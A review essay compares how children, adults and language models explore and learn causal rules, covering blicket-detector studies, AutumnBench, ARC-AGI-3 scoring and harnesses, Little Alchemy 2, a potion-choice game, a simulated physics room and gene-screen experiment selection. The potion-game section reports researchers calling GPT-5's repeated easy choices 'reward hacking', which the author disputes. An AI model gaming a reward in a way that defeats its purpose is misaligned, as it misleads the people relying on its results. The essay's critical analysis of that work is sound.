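In those experiments the researcher picked the evidence, but in *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (Kosoy, Liu and colleagues, 2022), 85 four- and five-year-olds gathered their own by playing freely with a virtual detector and three objects, two of them blickets. Some children had first seen one machine that followed an OR rule and one that followed an AND rule. The others had seen only ambiguous examples.

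Seventy-one percent of the children who had seen both rules produced enough evidence to identify the blickets, compared with 32% of the others. The first group tried about 5.4 different combinations, and the second tried about 3.8. Knowing which rules are possible evidently helps children search, much as a list of candidate rules led the Qwen3 models to run more negative tests in the number game.

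The children were inefficient compared with an ideal planner, which needs 3.5 to 4 tests on average. They pressed the test button about 12 times, often repeating combinations. About two thirds of them tried the same objects in different orders, and some tested the empty machine. Kosoy and colleagues think the children were checking possibilities left out of the planner's model, such as whether order matters or whether the machine is unreliable. That is plausible but hard to measure, because a child who was just enjoying the lights would also press the button again.

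Kosoy, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses*, trained reinforcement learners, programs that learn by trial and reward, in the same environment for up to three million steps. These early machine learners mastered the arrangements they had practised on but did badly on arrangements held back from training.

### How many tests the machine requires

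Suppose the player sees four objects, A to D, and knows that exactly two are causes. Six possible pairs and two possible rules give 12 hypotheses, or 3.58 bits of uncertainty if all are equally likely. Testing A alone switches the machine on under three hypotheses, those in which the rule is OR and the pair includes A. Testing A and B together switches it on under five of the six OR hypotheses (all except the pair C and D) and under one AND hypothesis (the pair A and B).

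| Objects on the machine | Hypotheses that predict "on" | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3 of 12 | 0.81 bits |
| Two | 6 of 12 | 1 bit |
| Three | 9 of 12 | 0.81 bits |
| Four | 12 of 12 | 0 bits |

The small difference between 0.81 and 1 bit grows if the player keeps testing single objects. If A, B and C fail in turn, the hypotheses fall from 12 to nine, then to seven, then to the six conjunctive ones. The three tests together have yielded 1 bit, which a single test of two objects would have yielded whatever its result. The player now knows that the rule is conjunctive but nothing about which objects are the causes.

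On an OR machine, though, testing objects one at a time works very well. The table compares two players who start differently but choose their later tests sensibly.

| Opening | Tests needed on an OR machine | Tests needed on an AND machine |
|---|---|---|
| Single objects until one works or three fail | 2 or 3 | 5 or 6 |
| Two objects together | 3 or 4 | 3 or 4 |

Starting with single objects therefore saves about one test if the machine follows the OR rule and adds about two if it follows the AND rule. A player who starts this way will be slower on AND machines even if the two rules are equally hard for an ideal player.

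Participants in the study by Samiei and colleagues faced a larger problem, because nobody told them how many objects were causes. Any of 16 sets of objects could be the causes, and either of two rules could apply, which made 32 hypotheses. Testing two objects still splits these almost exactly in half, while testing one is expected to give a little under 0.9 bits of information. No strategy can guarantee an answer in fewer than five tests.

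### Adults and six models on the same machine

In a study that appeared in June 2026, Samiei and colleagues assigned 306 adults to three equal groups. Explorers tested whatever combinations of objects they liked and stopped when they wanted. Observers served as yoked controls, each watching all of one explorer's tests and results. Proposers suggested their own tests but received the results of an explorer's tests instead. Half of each group had an OR machine and half had an AND machine, always with two causes among four objects. Afterwards, everyone said which objects were causes, and only then learned that there were two possible rules and chose between them.

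Six models explored in the same way as the first group, with 24 runs per rule. Below, a run or participant counts as successful only if the answers for both the objects and the rule were correct.

| Player | AND machine | OR machine | Tests per successful AND run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who explored | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) | 10.4 |
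| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) | 10.9 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 12.0 |

According to the abstract, some models approach human-level accuracy but often explore less efficiently. This understates the accuracy of GPT-5, which beat the average adult on both the OR and AND machines. GPT-5-mini was about level with adults.

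The number of tests gives little support to the claim about efficiency. GPT-5 used slightly fewer tests in its successful runs than successful adults did, so the counts don't show that people are more efficient than GPT-5. Two weaker models used fewer still, but this is weak evidence that they are efficient, because counting only successful runs favors a player who stops early and is sometimes lucky.

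Humans have an advantage only when the comparison uses the "top humans", who averaged 8.5 tests on the AND machine. This group had six people for each machine, although 34 people had the required perfect accuracy on the AND machine and 48 on the OR machine. The paper does not explain how the six were chosen. If the selection favoured people who finished quickly, the selection itself lowered the group's average number of tests. Even ignoring this problem, the gap of about two tests between the top humans and GPT-5 is less than twice its standard error.

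People and models tended to make different errors. On the AND machine, 16% of adults got both the rule and the objects wrong, and another 16% chose the right rule but the wrong objects. One person named the right objects but the wrong rule. When models misidentified the objects, they usually got just one wrong, which was less common among people. One possible explanation is that models mostly lose track of a detail or skip a final check, while some people misunderstand the machine altogether, but the paper doesn't test it.

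Many of the adults who failed on the AND machine seem to have stopped too soon. Adults averaged 9.6 tests on it overall, and those who succeeded averaged 11.2, so the 17 who failed must have averaged about six. That is close to the 6.4 tests adults averaged on the OR machine. Perhaps those who failed settled on an OR explanation and stopped after enough tests to solve an OR machine, or perhaps they were less interested.

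### Whether choosing the tests made the difference

Samiei and colleagues are mainly interested in why adults had done so badly in earlier studies. Their answer is that those adults had to watch, and that people who choose their own tests can find AND rules perfectly well. These are the results for the AND machine:

| Group | Right objects | Right rule |
|---|---|---|
| Explorers | 69% | 82% |
| Observers | 45% | 69% |
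| Proposers | 12% | 57% |

The explorers did better than observers who had the same evidence, so choosing the tests seems to help. With 51 people in each group, a rough 95% interval for the difference in naming the objects is 5 to 42 percentage points. The difference on the rule question is small enough to be due to chance.

The observers' results are a problem for the larger claim, because 69% of them chose the AND rule even though they only watched. In the second experiment by Lucas and colleagues, only 25% of adults gave the answer about D that an AND rule implies. Both groups were passive, so passivity can't explain the difference. The observers had better evidence, since an explorer's tests often settle the question, while the events in the older study were designed to leave it open. They also had an easier question, which named the AND rule as one of two options. Better evidence and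 a more helpful question therefore probably explain much of the adults' apparent recovery.

The proposers' result is harder to interpret. Their 12% is about what guessing would give and far below the observers' 45%, even though the paper's introduction describes them as doing as poorly as passive learners. Samiei and colleagues conclude that learning depends on seeing the results of one's own tests. But it is unclear from the paper whether proposers could see which objects the explorer had actually tested. If they saw only "on" or "off" from a test other than the one they had proposed, the evidence was misleading and anyone would have done badly.

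In an earlier study, *Actively Learning to Learn Causal Relationships* (Jiang and Lucas, 2024), adults also chose their own tests on a series of such machines. The machines followed OR rules, AND rules or rules that needed three blickets, and some were unreliable. The model that best predicted most people's choices was one in which they look for information about both the type of rule and the particular objects, and use what they learn on the next machine. This supports the view that adults can search for unusual rules when the task gives them a reason to.

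Samiei and colleagues' data can't show whether language models gain from choosing their own interventions, because all 288 model runs used active exploration. The paper's introduction nevertheless reports that models do not consistently gain from it. An earlier study did compare models that chose their own interventions with models that did not.

### The disjunctive bias in language agents

GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, turned the detector into a text game with four or eight objects, two of them blickets. At each step the agent moved one object on or off the detector and saw whether the light was on. It had up to 32 steps, and then had to say which objects were blickets. The team compared the agents with a random player and with an "oracle", a program that always makes the move with the highest expected information gain.

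Even with the best prompt for each model, agents did worse with eight objects than with four, and worse on AND machines than on OR machines. GX-Chen and colleagues call this preference for OR explanations a disjunctive bias. They argue that AND machines are not harder in themselves, because the oracle solved both kinds every time. With eight objects it took an average of 12.7 steps on AND machines and 14.6 on OR machines. This agrees with the small example above, in which a player who opens with two objects needs about the same number of tests for either rule. It also suggests that Samiei and colleagues go too far in saying that AND machines inherently require longer exploration. (Kosoy and colleagues' ideal planners did take longer on AND machines, but they were choosing among seven OR structures and only four AND ones.)

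A machine can still be harder for a player who isn't ideal. With eight objects there are 512 hypotheses, and the published elimination scores imply the following averages at the end of a game:

| Player | Hypotheses left, OR machine | Hypotheses left, AND machine |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 1 to 2 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23 | 65 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97 | 104 |
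| Random player | 30 | 64 |

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, explored AND machines no better than the random player did, and GPT-4o-mini explored both AND and OR machines worse than the random player. But the random player, which has no bias toward either rule, also left twice as many hypotheses standing on AND machines as on OR machines. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore rescaled each score against the random player's. On the new scale, where 1 is perfect and 0 is random, GPT-4o still dropped from 0.98 on OR machines to 0.38 on AND machines. DeepSeek-V3 dropped only from 0.58 to 0.47, and GPT-4o-mini did less badly on AND machines than on OR machines. The results varied so much from run to run that the evidence of biased exploration is only really convincing for GPT-4o.

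The evidence of biased inference is better, because it comes from giving every model the same observations. When the models received the oracle's observations, which rule out all but one hypothesis, all of them became more accurate on AND machines, so poor exploration had caused some of their errors. Most still did not reach near-perfect accuracy, and GPT-4o continued to do worse on AND machines than on OR machines, although the evidence was conclusive for both. In one wrong answer, GPT-4o incorrectly wrote that an object had switched the machine on by itself, and so identified it as the only blicket of the two under consideration.

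DeepSeek-R1 was the exception, because it was nearly perfect when given the oracle's observations, so its weakness was in gathering evidence. This may also explain why DeepSeek's reasoning model solved every OR machine but only a third of the AND machines in Samiei and colleagues' study, though nobody has tested this by giving the model better evidence in that version of the game.

More reasoning did not solve the problem. When GX-Chen and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of o3-mini and o4-mini, both models eliminated hypotheses more slowly on AND machines. In the number game, however, reasoning helped the Qwen3 models find more rules. The team suggests that reasoning might amplify a preference the model already has, or that training on problems with checkable answers might have made these models too specialised. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Having the model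 write out many hypotheses and eliminate them explicitly did help.

### Whether the bias resembles that of adults

To compare models with people, GX-Chen and colleagues rewrote the older experiments as text and used the human results from Gopnik and colleagues. They gave each model a transcript of a machine behaving in an OR, AND or ambiguous way, then one with three new objects, and asked whether the object in D's position was a blicket. Most of the models answered like the adults, tending towards the OR rule even after evidence for AND, while the four-year-olds' answers matched the evidence.

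The team speculates that models pick up the bias from text that adults wrote, but acknowledges that nobody has shown this. In much of everyday life one cause is enough, and even the four-year-olds leaned toward assuming this before they had seen a demonstration. A more general explanation, then, is that models and adults might both have learned a reasonable default from broadly similar experience, without models copying adults' mistakes.

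A second comparison used the children in Kosoy and colleagues' study, who explored both kinds of machine about equally. The models tried fewer combinations and stopped sooner on OR machines, which GX-Chen and colleagues take as further evidence of bias. This evidence is weak because, provided there are two blickets, a single object that activates the machine by itself shows that the rule is OR, so a player who stops sooner may simply be finished. The adults in Samiei and colleagues' study also used fewer tests on OR machines, and they solved 94% of them.

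The resemblance to adults is also based on adults who watched tests instead of choosing them. In Samiei and colleagues' study, both adults and models chose their own tests. Adults scored 27 percentage points lower on the AND machine than on the OR machine. GPT-5 scored 8 points lower, and the other five models scored between 33 and 67 points lower. By that measure, five of the six models had a stronger disjunctive bias than the adults, and GPT-5 had a weaker one.

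## Exploring an unfamiliar environment and deciding when to stop

Players of the causal machine knew they had to find out what switches it on. In an unfamiliar environment, a player may have to work out what the controls do, what needs explaining, and when they have learned enough. Researchers can't calculate expected information gain without a list of hypotheses, so they usually judge this kind of exploration by what the player can do afterwards or by how many actions it took.

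The tasks in this section leave different things to the player:

| Task | Instructions | What ends exploration |
|---|---|---|
| AutumnBench | Learn how this world works; a certain kind of test will follow | The player's decision |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Win the game (with no explanation of how) | Winning, or running out of actions |
| Little Alchemy 2 | Discover new elements | 500 attempts for models; people could quit at any time |
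| Potion game | Make any of six potions | A fixed number of trials |
| Glass room | Explore freely | The player's decision, or a turn limit |

### Learning a world before the test

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced AutumnBench, a benchmark built on 43 small grid worlds in which coloured objects follow hidden rules. The player can press arrow keys, click on a cell, wait for one step or reset the world, and earns no points for any of this. When ready, the player moves on to one of three tests: picking the missing part of a frame from six options, spotting the moment when a rule changes, or bringing the grid into a target arrangement. Each world has all three tests, which makes 129 problems in total.

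The team recruited 517 people online and tested five reasoning models from 2025: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and a large Qwen3 model. They report that humans outperformed all five models in every environment and on every type of test.

Twenty people attempted each problem, and the human score in that comparison is the 80th percentile of their scores, while each model had a single attempt. Online participants vary a lot in effort, which is a reason to use a high percentile. But it overstates how well people do on problems marked only right or wrong, because the human score is full marks once about five of the 20 succeed. If every person had a 40% chance of solving each such problem, the human score would be full marks on about 95% of them, while a model with the same 40% chance would score 40%. The gap in scores is therefore a poor measure of how the models compare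 with an average person.

The more interesting results concern how people and models explored. Suppose a player clicks on a red cell and presses the right arrow twice, and a block turns blue. The cause might be the click, the arrows or just the passing of time. If the player tries something else without resetting the world, the earlier actions may affect what happens next. After a reset, the player can press the right arrow twice without clicking. If the block still turns blue, the click was unnecessary. This is a controlled experiment, because the two runs start from the same state and differ only in the click. Waiting is another control, because it shows what the world does by itself. In the 17 worlds that involve chance, repeating the same actions shows how much the outcome varies.

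People seem to have used resets in roughly this way. Warrier and colleagues compared the actions just before a reset with those just after it and measured the longest series of actions that appeared in the same order in both. The overlap averaged 0.64 for people and between 0.19 and 0.36 for the models. People reset at least once in every environment, while Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the 43 environments and the other models never reset in three to eight of them.

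The paper also reports that resets made up about 12.5% of people's distinct actions and waiting another 12.5%, while the two together made up less than 7% for every model. These shares are hard to interpret because the method counts each distinct action once and treats clicks on different cells as different actions. If that description is taken literally, resetting ten times counts the same as resetting once, and clicking on many cells lowers the share for resets. A player with one reset, one wait and six other distinct actions would score 12.5% for each of the first two. People could also hardly avoid waiting, because their version ran at three to eight frames a second and recorded a wait whenever they did nothing, while the models could take as long as they liked over each step.

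The overlap and the number of skipped resets are therefore better evidence that people explored differently. But the overlap may be somewhat inflated if it includes those automatic waits, since a pause on each side of a reset would count as a match.

None of this shows that resets caused the higher scores. Warrier and colleagues leave that question to future experiments, which could start by removing the reset button for some people or making models replay their actions after a reset. They conjecture that people use resets to test hypotheses and that models overlook them. The models' traces offer some support, because they describe clicks and key presses as the informative actions. The team also found that some models kept to a rule after the test had contradicted it, so exploration probably doesn't explain the whole difference in scores.

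More expensive models did better in 25 of the environments, but in the other 18 performance did not improve steadily with cost. Because the models also differ in many other ways, this comparison is only a rough guide to what extra computation would do.

### Finding out how to win

Players in AutumnBench are told what kind of test to expect, but in ARC-AGI-3 they also have to discover the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 turn-based games, 25 of them public, played on a 64-by-64 grid. The player has up to five keys, an undo action and the ability to click on a cell, but isn't told what these do or what counts as winning. The official prompt for models states little more than that they are playing a game and should try to win. Each game has several levels that build on one another. *Schema* (2026), a paper on discovering unknown environments by inferring programs,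 reports 183 levels in the public set.

The score compares the number of actions a model took with the number a person needed. If *h* is the human baseline for a level and *a* is the model's count, the model's credit for finishing the level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% of the credit, and one that needs five times as many gets 4%. At that point the foundation stops the run to save money. Later levels carry more weight, so in a game with five levels the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last contributes 5/15. Time spent thinking does not affect the score. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that squaring the ratio of baseline actions to the model's actions penalizes unguided exploration particularly heavily.

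The statement that humans solve 100% of these games can mislead, because the foundation kept only games that at least two of the ten people who tried them had finished. As many as eight may have got stuck on a given game. The baseline for each level is the performance of the middle person among those who finished it, or the slower of the middle two if the number is even. Some people who finish a level would therefore score below 100% on it, and those who fail would score zero. An average person's score would be lower than the 100% that people achieve collectively.

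The best model at the release in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored only 0.50%. With five levels per game, a model that finished only the introductory level of every game, as fast as the human baseline, would have scored 6.7%. So Opus 4.6 was failing, or taking far too many actions, even on levels the designers meant to be easy.

Scores have risen very fast since then. The foundation's July 2026 report *Claude Opus 5* gave that model 30.16%, and its September report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gave GPT-6 Astra 62.7%. Several kinds of play could produce a score like Astra's. A model that finished every level with 26% more actions than the baseline would get about 63%, while one that matched the baseline on the first four of five levels and always failed the last would get 67%. The action count also combines actions used to learn how a game works with those used to win it, so it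 can't show which of the two improved.

Some of the rise may come from practice on similar games. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that models had effectively trained on the format of its two earlier benchmarks, whether or not their developers intended it. For instance, one of Google's Gemini models used the right colour names for the numbers in a grid, although the prompt hadn't said which number stood for which colour. ARC-AGI-3 has harder private games with different mechanics to make such practice less useful, but a developer might still benefit from training a model on large numbers of lookalike games.

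GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day in September, with a different scaffold, which the foundation calls a harness. The 62.7% came from the Standard harness, which runs all developers' models in the same way, and the foundation regards that score as the like-for-like figure. The 99.9% came from the Provider Adapter harness, which used features that OpenAI had designed for managing context, the text a model has in front of it at each step.

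Memory probably explains much of the gap. Every frame has 4,096 cells, so a complete record of a game soon becomes very large. If a model loses the part where it learned what a key does, it has to press the key again, and extra actions lower its score. The two results alone don't prove that this happened, or show which feature of the harness helped most.

A score of 99.9% means that the model finished practically every level and used about as few actions as the human baseline, or fewer. That score is the relevant one for judging what GPT-6 Astra can do with good memory tools. The Standard score is fairer for comparing models from different developers. Neither score measures how the model would compare with a person who had equally good notes.

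The foundation had reasons to distrust harnesses. Before the release, it hired researchers to build some for three public games and then tried them on the others. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with a harness and 0% without it, but in another it scored 0% either way. A harness can contain so much of its designer's knowledge of a game that the model has little left to discover. General help with memory seems less objectionable, since people remember what a key does without help.

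The foundation also took the 97.1% as evidence that models can read the grids well enough, which would make strategy the main obstacle. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* takes the opposite view in its subtitle, "Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3". The dispute matters because a model that misreads the screen will look like a poor explorer even if its plans are sensible.

### Novelty and usefulness

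In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) studied how players choose among many untried actions in Little Alchemy 2, a video game in which players combine elements to make new ones. Water and fire make steam, for example. The game starts with four elements and contains 720, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations produce anything.

Players could favour elements they have rarely used, which Pan and colleagues call uncertainty-driven exploration. Or they could favour elements that are likely to allow many more combinations, which is called empowerment. For example, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one, so making a human is much more useful.

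The human data came from 29,493 players. Each model made 500 attempts per run:

| Player | Average number of elements discovered |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| People (first 500 attempts at most) | 42 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85 |
| o1 | 177 |

DeepSeek-R1 and o1, the only reasoning models of the five, both did significantly better than people. The abstract presents only o1 as an exception to the models' poor performance.

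The models and the players made different numbers of attempts, however. The players made about 4.7 million attempts, or roughly 159 each, and 90% of them stopped before 500. GPT-4o had about three times as many attempts as the average person and still found fewer elements, so its disadvantage is larger than the table shows. DeepSeek-R1's advantage may be smaller than it looks, or may not exist, since many people would have found more elements had they continued. Comparing everyone after the same number of attempts would settle this. o1's lead is large, so it seems less likely to disappear. Recipes for the game are also easy to find online, so the models may have known some of them already.

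Pan and colleagues estimated what guided each choice. People weighed both usefulness and novelty, while most models gave almost no weight to usefulness. One exception, o1, gave usefulness more weight than people did. Making the models' output more random increased their preference for rarely used elements but didn't make them more likely to choose useful ones. This helped only a little, because trying more combinations at random is a poor strategy when so few work.

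The title's claim about thinking too fast comes from an analysis of Llama-3.1-70B, which passes information through a series of layers before it produces each word. Pan and colleagues looked for the internal signals that best matched novelty, usefulness and the model's eventual choice. The choice was clearest at layer 1 and novelty at layer 2, but usefulness only at layer 72. They infer that the model selects an element before it has computed how useful the element would be.

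The evidence for this appealing explanation is fairly weak. Some elements are more popular than others, and the model receives their names at the start, so a signal in the first layer can predict a choice even if the model makes it in a later layer. When the team switched off the late usefulness signal, choices based on usefulness declined, so information from a late layer must still have influenced the choice. Pan and colleagues say the underlying cause remains unclear.

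The behavioural difference is easier to accept. DeepSeek-R1 wrote much more than GPT-4o before each attempt, and used much of that text to predict outcomes and review past attempts. This fits the results from the number game, where reasoning also helped, although more reasoning did not help o3-mini and o4-mini explore AND machines.

### Choosing a goal

The stated aim in Little Alchemy 2 was to discover elements, whereas *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) let players choose their own goals. After a short practice, players had 144 trials. On each trial, they chose any one of six potions and then picked two or four ingredients in order. The flask filled if the recipe was right. Players then took a surprise test on all six recipes. Nobody had asked the 175 human participants to learn the recipes or offered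 them a reward for doing so.

Each model played 50 games. The table shows averages, including a later trial in which GPT-5.4 used the same kind of web page as the people had:

| Player | Correct while choosing freely | Correct on the six recipes in the test | Chose the same potion again |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% |
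| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 on the web page | 27% | 18% | 84% |

GPT-5 typically found one recipe, usually an easy one, and made that potion for the rest of the game. Its median test score was 17%, which is the score of a player who knows one recipe out of six. People gradually worked through the potions and, once they had learned several, often rehearsed them in turn.

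Molinaro and colleagues call GPT-5's behaviour "reward hacking", which means earning a reward in a way that defeats its purpose. That seems too harsh, because nobody had told the model that the purpose was to learn every recipe. The prompt presented a game about making potions, and GPT-5 made many potions. The result shows what the model does when the goal is open, but not how well it would explore if asked to learn all six recipes.

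The result is still useful to anyone who plans to leave the goal open. Most of the people explored without an incentive, while GPT-5 mostly did not. The main runs used GPT-5's minimal reasoning setting, but asking it to reason step by step, in up to 100 words, didn't change the pattern. Its success rate while choosing freely rose to 99%, but its test score rose only to 32%. Telling it to act like a student in the experiment also had little effect.

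Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than people on both measures of success and spread its choices over the potions almost as evenly as they did. The study concludes that no model fully matched people, but that conclusion also covers this model, which was more successful than people and varied less from game to game, so not every difference from people is a weakness.

People also tested ingredients in the order shown on the screen, trying the first with the second, then the first with the third, and so on. They made about 13 such tests per game, while the models averaged between 0.5 and 4. This method spares people from remembering every failed combination, whereas the models could reread theirs in the prompt. But shortening that history did not make the models more systematic. Gemini still learned all the recipes, so the method can't be essential.

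Claude Sonnet 4.5's results show the risk of drawing conclusions from one version of a task. It almost always chose the first potion on the list and rarely found the recipe. When Molinaro and colleagues replaced the potions with acrobatic moves but kept the same structure, the model's success rate when choosing freely rose from 7% to 45%.

### Noticing an anomaly and stopping too soon

The potion game gives the player six goals to choose from. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models no goals. They put the models in a simulated room with balls and boxes to push, throw and hold, and let them build tools such as pendulums and weighing platforms. In 14 of the 15 scenes, one physical law differed from ordinary physics. In one scene, for example, two balls rose into the air when they came close together. The prompt invited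 the models to explore freely and did not mention altered laws.

A run counted as a discovery if the final report identified the altered law and its conditions, and the experiments supported every claim in the report. GPT-6 Astra made discoveries in 16.7% of its runs, and the other 11 models made none. The percentages imply three runs per scene, so GPT-6 Astra made discoveries in 7 of 42 runs. The 95% interval is about 8% to 31%, which is too narrow because it treats repeated runs of the same scene as independent.

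In one scene, a constant force drove a red ball north, except that pushing or throwing any object paused the force for a while. GPT-6 Astra was holding a blue ball when the red one began to move. It postponed its planned collision test, measured the pause, and found that pushing the blue ball restarted it. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar movement and continued with its original plan. Neither model had instructions to look for anything odd, so the difference was whether it chose to investigate an unexpected event.

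The models often stopped early. GPT-6 Astra ended every run before the limit, using about 40 of the 100 available turns. When Yang and colleagues raised the limit to 500, it still stopped after about 41 turns, and its discovery rate was 14.3%, compared with 16.7% under the 100-turn limit, a difference of one run. Gemini 3.7 Flash stopped after only 11 turns on average.

The experiment doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra would have discovered more if it had continued, because the model never used the extra turns. Forcing it to continue would be a better test. Other results suggest that more turns might not be enough. Two GLM models used about 90 turns and Grok 4.7 about 85, and none of the three made a discovery. When Yang and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra that the laws might be altered and added a clue about each scene, it used fewer turns, about 31, and made discoveries in 12 of 42 runs (28.6%),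 compared with 7 without this help. The improvement could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that the number of turns was the main limit.

The evidence supported 97.6% of GPT-6 Astra's reports, but only 19.0% identified the law. In one run, the model stopped after correctly describing an attraction between two red balls, without establishing whether it depended on distance or applied to other red balls. Claude Opus 5 identified the law in 16.7% of its runs, but each of those reports made at least one claim that its experiments did not support.

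In the scene with ordinary physics, where there was nothing to find, 36.1% of reports across the 12 models still contained a false or unsupported claim. For example, DeepSeek's model concluded that a grey tile had low friction because a ball travelled further on it, but the ball was already moving before each push, whereas a fair test would have started it from rest.

The exact ranking is somewhat uncertain because GPT-6 Astra itself reviewed the tools that all the models designed, and another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged the reports. Seven of the 12 models had no reports that passed the check on evidence, while GPT-6 Astra passed almost every time. GPT-6 Astra may have been more careful, or the judge may prefer reports written in a familiar style. A second judge from another developer would help distinguish between these explanations.

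GPT-6 Astra's modest result here contrasts with its scores on ARC-AGI-3, but the two tests have very different criteria and also differ in how a player decides to stop. In ARC-AGI-3, the player can see when a level is over, and a player who hasn't yet won knows that something is still missing. The glass room has no such signal, so a model has to judge for itself when its explanation is complete. The adults who failed on AND machines seem to have made a similar judgment too early, settling on an explanation that fitted what they had seen. Yang and colleagues compared models only with one another, so we don't know how long people would keep exploring the glass room or how many of its laws they would find.

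## Choosing the next experiment with a limited budget

In the glass room, GPT-6 Astra stopped with more than half of its turns unused. Laboratories, by contrast, tend to have far more candidates than they can test and instruments that give slightly different readings each time. At every step they have to choose between testing a new candidate and repeating a promising measurement.

### A good candidate or a lucky reading

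Suppose a lab wants the most active variant of a protein, and the random error in each reading has a standard deviation of 7.3% of the true value. Variant A's true activity is 8.0 and variant B's is 7.6. If the lab measures each of them once, B will look better than A about 31% of the time. With four readings each, the error in the averages halves and B looks better about 16% of the time. This improvement takes six extra measurements, which could have gone to six new variants, and one of those might have been more active than both A and B.

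Luck becomes a bigger problem as the number of candidates grows. If the lab takes one reading from each of 30 variants that all have a true value of 7.6, the highest reading will average about 8.7. Testing more variants raises the chance of measuring a very good one, but also the chance that a mediocre one gets the highest reading.

Whether to repeat a measurement depends mostly on how large the noise is relative to the gaps between the leading candidates. One reading is usually enough to identify a candidate that is far ahead of the rest. If the leaders are nearly equal, one reading can't rank them, although choosing the wrong one then makes little difference. If readings are exact, repeating one adds no information.

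### Whether models use their results at all

This matters only if a model uses the results of its experiments, and an influential test suggested that models don't. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) had models choose experiments on genes and molecules. In the gene tasks, a model looked for "hits", genes that strongly affect a measurement, such as how much of the immune signal interleukin-2 a cell makes, when a lab disables them. It chose 128 genes in each of five rounds from more than 18,000, and the team looked up the results in a completed experiment.

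The team then repeated the task with shuffled results, so that each gene the model had tried came back with another gene's result. The shuffled list looks just as realistic as the true one but says nothing about which genes are hits. These are the average numbers of hits over the five datasets:

| Model | True results | Shuffled results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.1 | 54.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.1 |
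| Qwen-2-7B | 27.8 | 30.0 |

All three models did slightly better with false results. A random choice of 640 genes would include about 30 hits, so the Qwen model did no better than chance, and Claude's lead must have come from its prior knowledge of genes.

The shuffle shows that the true results didn't help the models choose better experiments. The models may still have responded to those results, since a model can change its choices a great deal without improving them. We also can't tell from the shuffle whether the models failed to learn or the dataset contained little they could have learned.

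Gupta and colleagues also ran two standard statistical methods on the same tasks, both of which predict how untested genes will behave from the genes tested so far. On the interleukin-2 data, one method found 148 hits, compared with 59 for Claude and fewer than 40 for the small models, so the results from tested genes clearly contained useful information. But on three of the five datasets, the better of the two methods found only 31 to 42 hits, when chance alone would give about 33. Those three datasets therefore provide little evidence about whether models can learn from feedback.

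The paper also concludes that the statistical methods consistently beat the models. That holds fairly well for the small models when they are compared with whichever method did better on each dataset. But Claude averaged 53, about level with the individual methods, whose averages ranged from 45 to 54.

Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026) at the biotechnology company Owkin replied with *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, which describes 800 replicated experiments on data from Cell Painting, a technique that stains cells and measures their appearance under a microscope. They compared an agent that updated its hypotheses after each round with a baseline that used only what the model had learned in training. They report that feedback raised the number of discoveries by 53.4%. The gain disappeared when they shuffled the results.

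Owkin's *Towards AI Scientists That Learn from the Lab* reports that agents with feedback found 166% to 185% more of the relevant genes than random selection. If that range and the 53.4% gain from feedback describe the same runs, the baseline without feedback found about 1.7 to 1.9 times as many as random selection, so prior knowledge would account for a large part of the success.

In *Biology-in-the-loop*, a Genentech study, Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026) used a third manipulation, withholding feedback in some runs. They assembled 1,389 completed CRISPR screens, experiments that disable many genes and record the effect of each, and kept 20 of the most recent for testing. A model chose 100 genes in each of ten rounds, either with or without labels showing which of the tested genes were hits. Feedback helped models from several developers, but it helped a program trained specifically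 for the task more.

The three manipulations take different things away from the model:

| Manipulation | What the model loses | What a lower score shows | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling the results | The true link between gene and result | The model was relying on that link | False results may mislead the model, which exaggerates the value of true ones |
| Removing the labels | The results, but not the list of tested genes | True results add something useful | The prompt also becomes shorter and different in form |
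| Giving no feedback | The results and the chance to revise | The whole cycle helps | Extra rounds might help even without results |

Owkin's combination of shuffling and a baseline without feedback is therefore more convincing than either control alone. The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that newer models use results better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and Owkin attributes its success to frontier models. But the studies also used different screens and prompts, and a model had little opportunity to learn in three of Gupta and colleagues' datasets.

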